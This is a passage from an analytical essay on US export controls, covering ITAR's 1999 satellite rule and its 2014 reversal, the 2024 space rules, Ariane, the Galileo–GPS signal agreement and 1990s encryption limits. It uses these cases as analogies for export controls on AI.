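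Some errors lead the surveys to understate losses. Companies cannot count invitations to bid that they never received, and the Air Force Research Laboratory left out opportunities that nobody had pursued. The surveys also missed manufacturers that had already left the business. On balance, the surveys probably overstate the losses on bids that companies made, but they may miss some of the customers who never requested a bid.

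### Why the market shares disagree

Market shares avoid the problem of asking companies about their own losses, but the published figures measure different things.

| Source | What it counts | US share before the rule | US share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Space Review | Commercial satellite manufacturing | 83% | 50% |
| Air Force Research Laboratory | Commercial communications satellites launched, all orbits | 84% (1994–1998) | 65% (2002–2006) |
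| Air Force Research Laboratory | The same, geostationary orbit only | 72% (1994–1998) | 62% (2002–2006) |
| Air Force Research Laboratory | Manufacturing revenue, government satellites included | 63% (1996–1998) | 42% (2002–2006) |

Later reports most often quoted a fall from 63 to 41 per cent, which comes from the revenue series with 2006 left out. In 2012 the Aerospace Industries Association gave a steeper fall, from 75 to 25 per cent. None of the series in the table comes near 25 per cent, so the association presumably counted something narrower, such as exports alone.

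Counting satellites gives a high American share for the 1990s because American companies built most of the small satellites for constellations in low orbit. Iridium alone launched 88 between 1997 and 1999. When these launches stopped, the American share of the count was bound to fall. The revenue series gives less weight to small satellites but includes satellites that governments bought, so it changes with the Pentagon's launch schedule as well as with the choices of foreign customers.

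The most useful figures here are for geostationary satellites, the large ones that stay above one point on the equator. Operators such as Arabsat and Telesat bought them. In these figures, the American share fell from 72 to 62 per cent.

If manufacturers launched about twenty such satellites a year, ten percentage points over five years would be only roughly ten satellites. China's orders from European and Israeli firms account for a good part of these, though not all the satellites it ordered were in orbit by the end of 2006. That might leave half a dozen for all other customers and causes. All these shares count satellites by builder rather than buyer, so they cannot show directly how allied operators behaved.

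### When a rule of March 1999 could first show up

Hoffner makes five objections to the case that ITAR drove customers away:

- The studies stop too early and miss a recovery in the American share, which reached 69 per cent in 2013 while ITAR still applied.
- They compare later years with 1996–1998, when manufacturers were launching satellites that customers had ordered years before.
- They ignore the telecoms crash.
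- By 2014 hardly anyone was selling ITAR-free satellites.
- Europe and China had reasons of their own to build up their space industries, whatever Washington did.

The revenue figures count each satellite in the year of its launch. The Space Review puts the gap between contract and launch at 20 to 30 months, and Hoffner puts it at three years or more. Suppose an operator was about to sign with an American manufacturer on 15 March 1999, the day the rule took effect, but chose Astrium instead. The loss would first affect American revenue between November 2000 and September 2001 on the first estimate, and in March 2002 or later on the second. Revenue for 1999 and nearly all of 2000 therefore came from orders placed before the rule. Revenue for 2001 may include both earlier and later orders, and 2002 is the first year in which most of the revenue could reflect the rule.

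The yearly figures behind the Air Force Research Laboratory's averages show when the share fell:

| Year of launch | US revenue | World revenue | US share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | $6.6 billion | $10.4 billion | 63% |
| 2000 | $6.0 billion | $11.5 billion | 52% |
| 2001 | $3.8 billion | $9.5 billion | 40% |
| 2002–2006 (average) | $4.2 billion | $10.2 billion | 42% |

About half the fall came in 2000, too early for the rule to have shifted more than a few orders. The rest came in 2001, and the rule could explain at most part of it. Over the next five years, when the rule's full effect should have been visible, the average share was slightly higher than in 2001.

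Congress passed the law five months before it took effect, so nervous customers could have started to leave early. The rule also covered satellites already under construction, so a slow licence could have pushed some launches, and their revenue, into a later year. Neither effect seems large enough to account for 23 percentage points in two years. The rule may still have kept the American share from recovering after 2001, but the studies that compare averages before and after 1999 cannot show this.

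The baseline years, 1996–1998, also mix two licensing systems, ITAR and the Commerce Department's. Most satellites launched in those years had been ordered between about 1993 and 1996. Hoffner says these orders fell under ITAR, but that overstates his case, since the Commerce Department already licensed the ordinary models.

The same arithmetic weakens a claim about Alcatel. The Space Review called the company the greatest beneficiary of US export policy, citing a rise in its market share from around 10 per cent in 1998 to over 20 per cent in 2004. But the first ITAR-free Spacebus 4000 went into orbit in April 2005. If the magazine counted satellites by year of launch, as it counted revenue, the ITAR-free model contributed nothing to that rise. Some customers may still have preferred Alcatel's ordinary satellites because of ITAR.

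### The telecoms crash and other causes

Around 2000 the satellite business lost many of its best customers. Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt, Teledesic cancelled its plans for a large constellation, and the American telecoms industry lost half a million jobs in two years. The Space Review acknowledged the downturn and wrote that it hurt American manufacturers more than their rivals. The American manufacturers' average revenue was 35 per cent lower in 2001–2003 than in 1996–2000.

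A slump would not by itself change market shares, but this one probably did because American companies had built most of the constellations and nobody was ordering new ones. The delay between order and launch applies to the crash as well as to the export rule, though. An order cancelled in 2001 would be missing from the launches of 2003 or 2004, so the crash is not a good explanation for the fall in 2000 either. The end of the constellation launches fits those dates better.

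American rocket companies' share of the international commercial launch market fell from 40 per cent in 1996–2000 to 20 per cent in 2002–2006. The Air Force Research Laboratory attributed this mainly to price competition and to the return to geostationary launches once the satellite constellations were in place. An American space industry could therefore lose half its market share in a few years for reasons that had little to do with export licences.

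The laboratory noted that European governments were also investing directly in the commercial side of their satellite manufacturers, whereas American public money went to military and civil government needs. European manufacturers brought out three new satellite platforms in the five years to 2006 and were developing a fourth, while American companies had introduced none since 1999. This supports Hoffner's point that Europe had its own reasons to compete. He asks why, if ITAR prompted the investment, Europe did not invest more in the 1980s, when the same controls were in force. The question is fair, but the 1999 rule may still have made an existing policy easier to justify.

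The disappearance of ITAR-free satellites, which he cites, shows that one product line failed, but not whether customers had moved to ordinary European satellites to avoid some of the paperwork.

### The 69 per cent

American manufacturers earned $10.9 billion of the $15.7 billion in world satellite manufacturing revenue in 2013, a record share after fourteen years of ITAR. Those figures include satellites that the US government bought, a market that foreign manufacturers could hardly enter, so the record is weak evidence that the industry withstood ITAR.

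In 2013, American satellite manufacturers' revenue rose by a third from $8.2 billion, while foreign manufacturers' revenue fell from $6.4 billion to $4.8 billion. *SIA 2014 State of the Satellite Industry Report Shows Continued Industry Growth* (Boucher, 2014) reports that the Satellite Industry Association attributed the American increase to the delivery of many high-value satellites to US government customers.

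The Satellite Industry Association's *State of the Satellite Industry Report* (2015) shows how much US government contracts could raise the American share of satellite manufacturing revenue. In 2014 that share was 63 per cent, and the contracts supplied 75 per cent of American manufacturers' revenue. American manufacturers earned about $2.5 billion from other customers, against $5.9 billion for foreign manufacturers, so excluding the contracts lowers the American share to 30 per cent. This understates American competitiveness, because the foreign total includes satellites that other governments bought from their own industries.

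Orders for commercial geostationary satellites avoid most of this problem and can be counted before launch. From 2008 to 2014 American manufacturers won 94 of 169 orders, or 56 per cent. Their yearly share fluctuated between a low of 43 per cent in 2011 and a high of 67 per cent in 2012, and was 65 per cent in 2013.

The recovery that Hoffner describes therefore came mostly from American government spending. In the market where foreign customers had a choice, the American share was lower than in the 1990s and somewhat lower than in 2002–2006, although orders and launches are not strictly comparable. Still, after more than a decade under ITAR, American companies were winning over half the orders, and they did very well in 2012 and 2013. Reuters' *Satellite industry revenue tops $208 billion in 2015* reports that they won 11 of 17 orders, also 65 per cent, in 2015, the first full year after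 the government relaxed the rule.

### A study with a comparison group

None of the satellite studies could compare companies under the rule with similar companies outside it. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) made that kind of comparison for a different American rule. In June 2007 the Commerce Department began to require licences for certain civilian products if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were destined for military use in China. A draft of the rule had covered 77 categories of goods. After public comments and a review, the department dropped 18 and controlled the other 59.

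The economists compared Chinese firms that had imported any of the 59 before 2007 with firms that had imported only the 18, and measured how the gap between the two groups changed after the rule. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession. It assumes that the gap would have stayed the same without the rule.

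The affected firms' imports of the controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5 per cent relative to the comparison group. Their spending on research and development rose by 49.1 per cent and their patent applications by 41.3 per cent. The firms filed more patents in both the controlled technologies and unrelated ones, so they were doing more than copying the missing parts. Chinese companies that supplied them with similar goods increased their patenting in the controlled technologies by 361 per cent, but from a tiny base, so the increase was about 0.07 applications per firm.

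The evidence that research spending and patents rose is weaker than the evidence that imports fell. When Liu and colleagues paired each affected firm with a closely matched one, the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant, though the increase in patents was. Another method, which needed complete data for every year and so used far fewer firms, gave the opposite pattern. Patents are also a better measure of research effort than of its success. The affected firms' sales fell by 3.4 per cent relative to the others, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra research led to lasting gains in technology or productivity.

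This is better evidence that export controls can provoke a response than anything in the satellite surveys, but it concerns firms in a rival country. Chinese firms had good reason to expect the restrictions to last, since the rule targeted China and few of them could qualify for advance approval. European satellite companies mostly faced delays rather than refusals, so they had less reason to pay for years of research to replace an American part.

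Allies could also switch suppliers more easily. The Chinese firms did not replace the lost American goods with goods from elsewhere, and their total imports of the controlled products fell by 55.4 per cent. That may be partly because the Commerce Department's criteria for choosing which products to control included whether other countries sold the same thing. A Canadian or Saudi satellite operator, by contrast, could order from Astrium or Alcatel. Where a good foreign supplier already exists, an ally may do less research of its own than the Chinese firms did and still move away from American products sooner.

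## The 2014 reversal and what it recovered

The president could not undo the 1999 rule alone, because Congress had put satellites on the Munitions List by statute. According to *Release of National Security Report*, a White House fact sheet about the satellite rules, satellites were the only items on the list that he could not reclassify. In June 2009 the House passed a bill that would have given him that power, but it never became law. That August President Obama ordered a review of the whole export control system, military and civilian.

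The review's case on satellites appeared in April 2012 in the Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy*. It reports that in 2011 the Pentagon reviewed 1,935 licences for satellite parts going to 36 partner countries. The Pentagon approved 95.7 per cent without changes and attached conditions to another 4 per cent. It refused or sent back 0.3 per cent, or about six, so for these countries the licence requirement rarely did more than delay delivery.

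The two departments also argued that when strict controls led foreign manufacturers to stop buying American parts, the US government learned less about what those manufacturers' countries were building. This is similar to the worry about AI, although the departments offered it as a judgement, not as something they had measured.

Congress gave the power back in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2013, which Obama signed on 2 January 2013. The Commerce and State Departments proposed new rules that May and published them in May 2014. Most took effect on 10 November 2014.

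### What an allied buyer gained

The rules moved ordinary communications satellites, lower-performance imaging satellites and hundreds of thousands of specific parts from ITAR to the EAR. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2014) put them under four new codes: 9A515 for hardware, 9B515 for test and production equipment, 9D515 for software and 9E515 for technology. Exporters call the group "9x515". A Commerce licence was free and normally lasted four years, and a company could apply for one before it had a purchase order.

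Many allied buyers no longer needed a licence. Canada had a blanket exemption. For the other 35 partner countries, an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization let American companies ship most 9x515 items without a licence if the buyer accepted certain conditions in writing. The exception did not cover the most sensitive technology, such as some know-how for radiation-hardened chips.

European manufacturers probably gained more from the EAR's 25 per cent allowance for American content. The German company that had needed State Department approval because of a piece of plastic film could now sell its satellite to most of the world without US approval, as long as the satellite's American content stayed within that limit.

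The allowance did not apply to China or to other countries under a US arms embargo. A European satellite with a single American connector designed for space use still needed a licence to go there, and the Commerce Department would refuse it. The country of launch counted as a destination too, so a French operator could not put such a satellite on a Chinese rocket. One company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security to extend the 25 per cent allowance to China. The bureau replied that the 2013 act required a zero allowance, and that it would have chosen zero anyway. Another company complained that China now faced a flat refusal for commercial satellite parts but a case-by-case review for some military goods that had also left the Munitions List.

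This left the term "ITAR-free" with little meaning. A French satellite full of American 9x515 parts contained nothing controlled under ITAR, yet it still could not be launched from China. A manufacturer that wanted to use Chinese rockets had as much reason as before to design its satellites without American parts.

The State Department kept control over exports of military and intelligence satellites, high-performance imaging satellites and sixteen technologies with military uses, including some antennas and star trackers. It also kept control over the kind of help that had caused the trouble at Xichang. According to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Satellites and Spacecraft Shift from USML to CCL* (2014), an American who helped to fit a satellite to a foreign rocket, or to work out why a launch had failed, was still providing a defence service under ITAR, regardless of who had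 made the satellite.

### Why Congress agreed

Hoffner reports that some congressional staff called ITAR-free satellites the most compelling argument for reform. He doubts that they were the real reason and suggests two others.

One is money. Automatic budget cuts took $37 billion from the Pentagon in 2013, and its space budget fell by 62 per cent, so the industry needed more commercial customers. But the review had begun in 2009, and Obama had signed the law before those cuts took effect. The prospect of cuts may still have helped, since Via Satellite reported in 2011 that the Pentagon was already spending less on satellites.

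The other is China. When satellites came off the Munitions List in 1996, the arms embargo stopped covering them, although a launch in China still needed a presidential waiver. This time Congress insisted on keeping the embargo. Kevin Wolf, the assistant secretary of commerce who worked on the reform, said in 2016 that this had been one of the legal conditions. Mike Gold of the space company Bigelow Aerospace had anticipated it in 2010, when he said that "you have to completely take China off the table".

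The China ban explains how members who blamed the 1996 transfer for the Xichang affair could vote for another one. The simplest explanation for why the administration wanted the change is that it was revising every category of the Munitions List and needed Congress's permission for this one. To get that permission, officials had to show that the existing rule was bad for security. Jeff Foust, then an analyst at the consultancy Futron, predicted in 2011 that reform would pass only on those grounds. A European satellite built to escape American law was a good example to give Congress, even though Thales Alenia Space had sold only eight.

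Gates used the example as defence secretary in 2010, and the two departments used it again in 2012. This suggests that the example was persuasive, but it is not quite evidence that ITAR-free satellites had done much commercial damage.

### How long each step took

| Date | Event | Time since the rule took effect |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March 1999 | Satellites return to the Munitions List | – |
| 2002 | Alcatel starts to market ITAR-free satellites | About 3 years |
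| 12 April 2005 | China launches the first one, Apstar 6 | 6 years 1 month |
| 13 August 2009 | Obama orders the export-control review | 10 years 5 months |
| 2 January 2013 | Obama signs the law that lets him move satellites | 13 years 10 months |
| August 2013 | Thales Alenia Space settles with the State Department, having already dropped the line | 14 years 5 months |
| 10 November 2014 | Most of the new rules take effect | 15 years 8 months |

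Alcatel took about three years to offer an alternative and about three more to put one into orbit. The US government began its review only after the French satellites had been flying for four years, and then took five years and three months to produce a working rule.

The product line also ended at least fifteen months before the reform took effect, so the new rules cannot have caused its end. They did not remove its main selling point either.

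Many satellites work for about fifteen years, so an operator that ordered one in 1999 could have had it built, launched it and used it for most of its life before the rule changed in 2014. It would not have made sense for that operator to wait for the US to relax the rule, and a government deciding whether to fund its own parts industry had even less reason to wait.

### Whether the lost business came back

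The last step in the argument about AI is the claim that lifting controls later does not restore American influence. The satellite industry offers a test of this claim. Reinsch, who had by then left government to run a trade association, told Via Satellite in 2011 that the lost market share was "permanently lost", then said more mildly that the industry could not get it *all* back. Marco Caceres of the Teal Group, another consultancy, doubted that dropping ITAR would make a radical difference. Foust did not expect American market share to rise quickly either, though he thought small subcontractors might gain a good deal.

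"Permanently" was too strong a word for complete satellites. American manufacturers won the same share of orders for large commercial satellites in 2013, with ITAR still in force, as in 2015, the first full year after the reform. The 2015 result is weak evidence of a recovery, because there were only 17 orders that year. If the manufacturers' chance of winning each order had stayed at the 2008–2014 average of 56 per cent, they would still have had about a three in ten chance of doing at least that well. The business they regained seems to have come back mostly without the reform's help.

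Arabsat shows that a customer can return. It reportedly chose Astrium in 2003 because of export controls, and eleven and a half years later it ordered from Lockheed Martin. That order came five months after the new rules took effect, but the reform may not have prompted it. Saudi Arabia, where Arabsat has its headquarters, was not one of the 36 partner countries, so the purchase still needed a licence, though a different one. A purchase of that size also takes time to negotiate, so the two sides had probably begun talking while satellites were still under ITAR.

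After 2015 the market changed so much that its totals are weak evidence of what export rules did. SpaceX builds thousands of Starlink satellites for its own use and launches them on its own rockets. These satellites raise the American share of satellites launched, even if no foreign customer has changed its mind about American suppliers. Iridium's constellation inflated the 1990s figures in the same way, on a far smaller scale.

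Meanwhile operators were ordering fewer large communications satellites. Orders fell from about 24 a year in 2008–2014 to 17 in 2015, and demand weakened further after that. With so few orders, one contract moves the American share by six percentage points or more. SpaceX's low launch prices also made Chinese rockets less attractive, and a cheap Chinese launch had been the main reason for an operator like Eutelsat to pay extra for an ITAR-free satellite. ITAR-free satellites might well have stayed off the market after 2014 even if Congress had not changed the rule.

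The evidence from component suppliers supports Reinsch more strongly. Before the reform, several told the Bureau of Industry and Security about losses that a change in the law would not reverse. One said European companies had asked local suppliers to design products similar to its own, which those suppliers then also sold in the United States. A very small company was helping European and Japanese firms build their own thrusters under licence because it had so much difficulty selling abroad. Another company knew that licensing its designs overseas would create competitors, but it needed the income to survive. A foreign supplier that has already paid to develop and test a part has good reason to keep selling it after the American original becomes easier to buy.

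The bureau hoped that reform would bring in new exporters. It counted 1,941 organisations that supplied the kinds of product likely to move to the EAR, of which 1,288, mostly small businesses, did not use the export control system. Thirteen of the twenty most common destinations for American space exports qualified for the new exception. The bureau compiled these figures before the rules took effect, so they show only the potential for new exports.

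The European content of European satellites is the best measure of what American suppliers lost. The American share of the electronics in these satellites was already falling when the rule changed in 2014. Easier licences also left European governments with other reasons to keep replacing American parts, such as jobs. Thales Alenia Space and other European manufacturers still use American parts, but even after the reform they have more alternatives than they had in 1999.

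The clearest permanent loss is China, where American companies have been unable to compete under either set of rules. Congress chose to keep that market closed, so China provides no evidence about whether customers would have come back.

### The 2024 rules and the limit on radar satellites

The next large revision came ten years later. The National Space Council, which coordinates US space policy, asked for a review in 2018. Akin Gump's *First Significant Changes in Over a Decade to US Export Controls* (2024) sets out the four linked rules that the two departments published on 23 October 2024, of which two took effect and the others were only proposals.

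The final rule removed most of the remaining Commerce licence requirements for spacecraft going to Australia, Canada and Britain, including imaging satellites and satellites that service others in orbit. The Commerce Department had not refused any applications for the affected items in more than five years. An interim rule let companies send certain spacecraft components, but not whole spacecraft, to over 40 allies and partners without a licence, so these buyers no longer needed the 2014 exception and its paperwork for such parts.

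The proposals would have moved more items from ITAR to the EAR and created exceptions for space tourism, research and some NASA programmes. They were still proposals in February 2026, according to *U.S. space export controls* (Mannino and Perry, 2026). On 15 June the White House received a follow-up to the interim rule for review (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Sends Space-Related Export Controls IFR to OMB*, 2026).

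In July 2026 the Commerce Department added the United Arab Emirates to the group of countries that qualify for its most generous exceptions, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE*. The 2014 satellite exception uses the same group. The Emirates had been among the friendly countries left out when Washington first eased the satellite rule for allies in 2000. Canada has had the easiest terms throughout, but Boucher (2026), in *U.S. space transportation policy leaves Canada's export status open*, reports that a policy issued in August put off the question of its export-control status until mid-December.

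High-resolution radar satellites, which can take images through cloud and at night, have remained under ITAR. The limit is based on bandwidth, because a wider band gives a sharper image. The departments' 2012 draft would have released only radars below 300 megahertz (MHz). The 2024 changes set the limit at 500 MHz, but Frank Backes, chief executive of the American manufacturer Capella Space, told SpaceNews that no significant commercial operator worked at or below that limit. Capella's own satellites used 600 MHz, and the company planned to reach 1,200 MHz, as Umbra, another American company, and Iceye of Finland already had.

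Umbra reached the same bandwidth as Iceye while subject to ITAR, so Iceye's success does not prove that ITAR created a rival. But a buyer such as Japan could now get a comparable satellite from Finland without an ITAR licence, and SpaceNews wrote that the American paperwork might make Iceye the more attractive choice. Ten years after the reform, American radar companies were making much the same complaint that communications satellite makers had made in 2000.

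## Three other cases: Ariane, Galileo and encryption software

Allies have had reasons besides the satellite rules to replace American technology. Europe built its own rocket, Ariane, and its own navigation satellites, Galileo, although American ones were available. In the 1990s, foreign companies sold encryption software that American companies could not export. These cases resemble AI in ways that a satellite sale does not. A provider can withdraw rocket launches and navigation signals, as it can a US-hosted model, while encryption software, like an open-weight model, cannot be recalled once distributed.

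### Ariane and the launch of Symphonie

From 1965 to 1981 American rockets launched every commercial satellite. Washington was willing to launch satellites for its allies, but it wanted to protect Intelsat, the international consortium that ran a single worldwide satellite network. The American company Comsat managed Intelsat and at first held 61 per cent of it. A 1965 presidential directive ruled out American help that would significantly encourage other countries to develop their own communications satellite systems. President Johnson softened the directive in 1967.

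In 1968 the managers of Symphonie, a Franco-German project to build two experimental communications satellites, asked NASA to launch them. NASA replied that October that it would do so for a fee, provided that both sides agreed the satellites were experimental. Any later regular service would have to follow Intelsat's rules. The managers concluded that NASA would not launch a commercial successor.

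*The genesis of Ariane 1*, a history by the rocket's manufacturer, ArianeGroup, traces Ariane to this dispute. It says the US refused to launch Symphonie without a "draconian non-compete clause". The order of events does not quite fit this account.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1964 | European governments ratify the agreement to build a rocket, Europa |
| July 1966 | They approve a larger version, Europa II, for communications satellites |
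| October 1968 | NASA sets its conditions for launching Symphonie |
| November 1971 | A Europa II launch fails |
| March 1972 | The French space agency starts to design a replacement |
| 31 July 1973 | European ministers agree to build the replacement, later named Ariane |
| June 1974 | France and West Germany accept the American conditions for Symphonie |
| 24 December 1979 | Ariane flies for the first time |

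Europe was trying to build a rocket before anyone asked NASA to launch Symphonie. The governments signed the Ariane arrangement on 21 September 1973, according to the Sénat's *Projet de loi autorisant l'approbation de l'Arrangement entre certains Gouvernements européens* (1973), about nine months before they settled the terms of the Symphonie launch. By then they needed an American rocket because their Europa rocket had failed. NASA put the first Symphonie into orbit in 1974, according to Dubois in *Vega And Ariane 6 Woes Drive European Space Launch Crisis*.

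The American conditions still mattered, but mainly to undecided countries. France wanted a rocket anyway. In October 1972 Stoessel, a State Department official, wrote in *Information Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for European Affairs* that the French wanted to be able to launch any satellite they wished, and might also hope the work would help with their next military missiles. The British were content to use American rockets. The West Germans expected to learn more from a modest part in NASA's Space Shuttle programme than from building a rocket inferior to American ones of the mid-1960s. France could not afford to develop the rocket alone, so it had to persuade some of these governments to join.

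NASA had been inviting the Europeans to join the Shuttle programme since 1969, but they could not pay for both the Shuttle and their own project. The 1971 *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rogers to President Nixon* reports that, in return for dropping their project, the Europeans insisted on an assurance that the United States would launch their regional communications satellites.

Washington offered to launch European satellites and then weakened the offer. In October 1970 the State Department said it would launch a European satellite unless two-thirds of Intelsat's 77 members voted against it, so Europe needed only 26 of them not to oppose it. In February 1971 the department said two-thirds would have to vote in favour, which meant Europe needed 52 supporters. *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)* acknowledges that Comsat had complained about the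 launch offer in December 1970. American aerospace companies were also lobbying against it.

Europe's space research organisation then adopted a purchasing rule that took account of a possible American refusal. It would prefer a European rocket that cost no more than 125 per cent of the price of a comparable foreign one. If the United States refused a launch, this limit would no longer apply, and the organisation could pay the full cost of the European rocket, including its development. An American refusal would therefore have removed the main financial objection to a European rocket.

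In 1972 the West Germans told the State Department that firmer launch assurances might convince other European countries that they did not need their own rocket. Nixon issued a new assurance on 9 October, but it still depended on "relevant international agreements", which for communications satellites meant Intelsat. The Belgian science minister, Charles Hanin, later called the American terms totally unacceptable because they would have confined European satellites to serving Europe. André Lebeau, a former president of the French space agency, thought that if the Americans had sold the two Symphonie launches without special conditions, Ariane's supporters could never have got it approved.

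Lebeau may be right, since the vote was close to failing anyway. But the other governments also wanted something in return for their support. According to ESA's *The origins of Ariane* (2009), West Germany got European backing for Spacelab, a laboratory to fly on the Shuttle, and Britain got backing for a maritime communications satellite. The American conditions probably helped France win over its partners, but they do not explain why France wanted the rocket.

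Ariane first flew six years and five months after the ministers approved it. Astronautix's *Ariane 1*, an online encyclopaedia entry, puts the development cost at 2 billion ECU, the forerunner of the euro, at 1986 values. Arianespace later launched most of the world's commercial satellites, about 65 per cent at one stage. It was helped by launch failures that grounded all four main American launch vehicles in 1986, although Ariane also failed that year and did not fly again until September 1987.

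Washington could no longer use Intelsat's rules to decide which European communications satellites reached orbit. It had used that power mostly to protect a commercial network that greatly benefited American companies, so losing it did little harm to security. A separate 1964 directive covered missile technology, but France had tested its own nuclear missiles well before it proposed Ariane.

Ariane's lead did not last, which shows that a substitute can succeed for decades and still fall behind if its owners do not keep up with the technology. *SpaceX winning launch race* (Forrester, 2017) gives Arianespace 45 per cent of the commercial market in 2014 and SpaceX 20 per cent. By 2017 SpaceX was claiming 45 per cent to Arianespace's 40. The Parliament Magazine's *The EU's space ambition has a rocket problem* reports 193 American launches in 2025 and seven European ones. Europe had no independent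 access to space for a time before Ariane 6 entered service in July 2024. In 2023 the European Commission signed a €180 million contract with SpaceX to launch satellites for Galileo, the system Europe was building to reduce its dependence on American navigation signals.

### Galileo and the power to degrade GPS

The United States never banned its allies from using GPS, its satellite navigation system, and anyone with a receiver can use the satellites' timing signals to work out a position. But the US military runs the system, and until 2000 it deliberately added errors to the civilian signal. Under this policy, called selective availability, a civilian receiver could be wrong by about 100 metres, while military receivers were much more accurate.

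President Clinton ended the policy on 1 May 2000, and civilian accuracy improved to between 10 and 20 metres almost at once. The government kept other ways to deny the signal, which it said it could use in a particular region if national security required it. In 2007 it announced that its next generation of satellites would not be able to add the errors.

Europe had started planning an alternative by then. In January 1998, more than two years before selective availability ended, the European Commission sent governments a paper on satellite navigation, according to its *Proposal for a Decision of the Council* (2004). EU transport ministers released the money to develop Galileo in March 2002, nearly two years after selective availability ended, so the better civilian signal did not persuade them to drop the project. If their concern was that a foreign military could change the service without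 asking them, a better signal could hardly have resolved it.

They also hoped to make money. Under the original plan, a private company would run Galileo and earn revenue from it. Three groups of companies were competing for the contract in 2004, according to EMTA's *EU and US sign an agreement on interoperability between GALILEO and GPS* (2004). The plan collapsed in 2007, when the companies would not accept the financial risk, and the EU decided to pay for the system itself. It budgeted about €3.4 billion for satellite navigation in 2007–2013 and about €7 billion for 2014–2020, including a smaller system that improves GPS signals over Europe. Since private investors would not take the risk, the wish for independence probably kept the project going.

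Galileo began its first services on 15 December 2016, nearly nineteen years after the Commission's paper. *EU-US strike sat-navigation deal* (Amos, 2004) reported that the EU expected the whole system to be working before 2010. Europeans kept using GPS in the meantime, and they still use it alongside Galileo, since ordinary receivers now combine signals from both systems.

The main dispute with Washington was about radio frequencies. One of Galileo's planned signals would have overlapped with M-code, a new military signal the Pentagon was introducing. Silicon Semiconductor explains that in a war, American forces would want to jam every navigation signal an enemy might use while continuing to use their own, and that they could not jam an overlapping Galileo signal without disrupting M-code. In January 2004 the State Department (2004) was publicly asking for the two signals to be separated,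 and presented this as a requirement of NATO as well as of the United States.

After more than four years of talks, the US and the EU signed an agreement on 26 June 2004. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2004) presented it as a deal covering both GPS and Galileo, although Galileo did not yet have a satellite in orbit. The EU changed some of Galileo's signals so that American forces could jam them locally without losing M-code, the military GPS signal. The exact tests that Galileo's signals had to pass are in classified documents, whose titles are listed in an annex published by the Austrian Parliament. In the agreement's preamble, available on EUR-Lex, both sides accept the need to prevent misuse of satellite navigation without unduly degrading civilian signals.

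In return, the United States agreed to use the same basic structure for a future civilian GPS signal, which would make it easier to build receivers for both systems. The Commerce Department's *GPS-Galileo Agreement* also lists trade terms, including a duty to consult before making any civilian navigation system compulsory. Loyola de Palacio, the EU's transport commissioner, said improvements to Galileo had solved the overlap, according to the State Department's *U.S., EU to Sign Landmark GPS-Galileo Agreement* (2004). In 2007 the two sides adopted an improved common signal, described in *MBOC agreement*.

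So Washington obtained a security concession over a system that it did not own and had not paid for. It was well placed to do so because most EU countries were also in NATO and had an interest in protecting M-code, and European companies wanted their receivers to work with GPS, which already had 28 satellites. Galileo was also still being designed during the talks, so changing a signal meant changing a specification rather than replacing satellites.

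Washington lost the ability to deny accurate navigation to everyone in a region by changing its own signal. A receiver that can use Galileo will keep working, so American forces have to jam Galileo with equipment within range. A European government that hosted its own AI model could make a similar bargain with Washington on matters such as which requests the model refuses, but it could not do so for an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

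### Encryption and the offer of easier exports

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of ones and zeros, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. For most of the 1990s the State Department treated encryption software as a munition and generally allowed companies to export commercial products only if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key, the length used in the US government's standard for unclassified data, has 65,536 times as many. In July 1998 a purpose-built machine found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. At the same speed it would have needed about three seconds to find a 40-bit key.

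Americans could use encryption of any strength at home. But most software companies did not want to pay to make separate versions for Americans and foreigners, so the export limit also affected what Americans could buy. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* describes this effect as deliberate.

US rules were also stricter than those of most allies. In 1991 the Western countries that coordinated their export controls agreed to lift restrictions on mass-market encryption software. Most of them did, according to *Crypto Law Survey* (Koops, 2005), but the United States kept its own rules. A customer in Germany or Finland could therefore buy stronger software from a local company than from an American one.

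In October 1996 the Clinton administration offered to let software companies export encryption of any strength if it had "key recovery", meaning that a third party holds a spare key that the authorities can obtain to read messages. Companies could also export 56-bit products without key recovery if they promised to develop a version with it within two years. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* sets out these terms, which accompanied a transfer of responsibility for commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department.

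Encryption is the closest of the three cases to safety leverage, because Washington offered permission to export in return for a safeguard. It wanted the police and intelligence agencies to be able to read the messages of criminals and hostile states, much as the host of an AI model can check what its users are asking for.

Companies saw some value in spare keys, since employees lose keys and files become corrupted, but they objected to the government's part in deciding who would hold the keys and who could use them. Foreign customers had even less reason to accept the arrangement, because it exposed them to risk for the benefit of American investigators. In September 1998 a Commerce Department advisory committee reported that foreign governments and security companies were telling customers that all American encryption had a back door, a false claim that the key-recovery policy made easy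 to believe.

Foreign companies used the rules in their advertising. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a survey from George Washington University, collected examples. Cybernetica of Estonia promised "long keys and no backdoors". Data Fellows of Finland told customers that its products did not fall under ITAR, much as Alcatel did a few years later with its ITAR-free satellites. The German company Utimaco guaranteed that no government required it to deposit its keys.

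The survey counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 products and 29 countries in December 1997. British companies made 139 of the 805 and German companies 104. At least 167 used well-known algorithms with keys longer than 56 bits. On average, foreign products were about as good as American ones.

These figures show that foreign customers had alternatives, but not that export controls had created them. The survey counted products rather than sales, so a free program counted as much as the firewall from Check Point, an Israeli company with more than 30,000 customers. Online business was growing quickly, and the researchers expected the number of American products had risen too. The last full count, in 1997, had found 963 American products, more than all the foreign ones combined. The researchers found the 149 additional products in three weeks,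 mostly by searching the web, so some may have been on sale before 1997. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group that opposed the controls, paid for part of the work.

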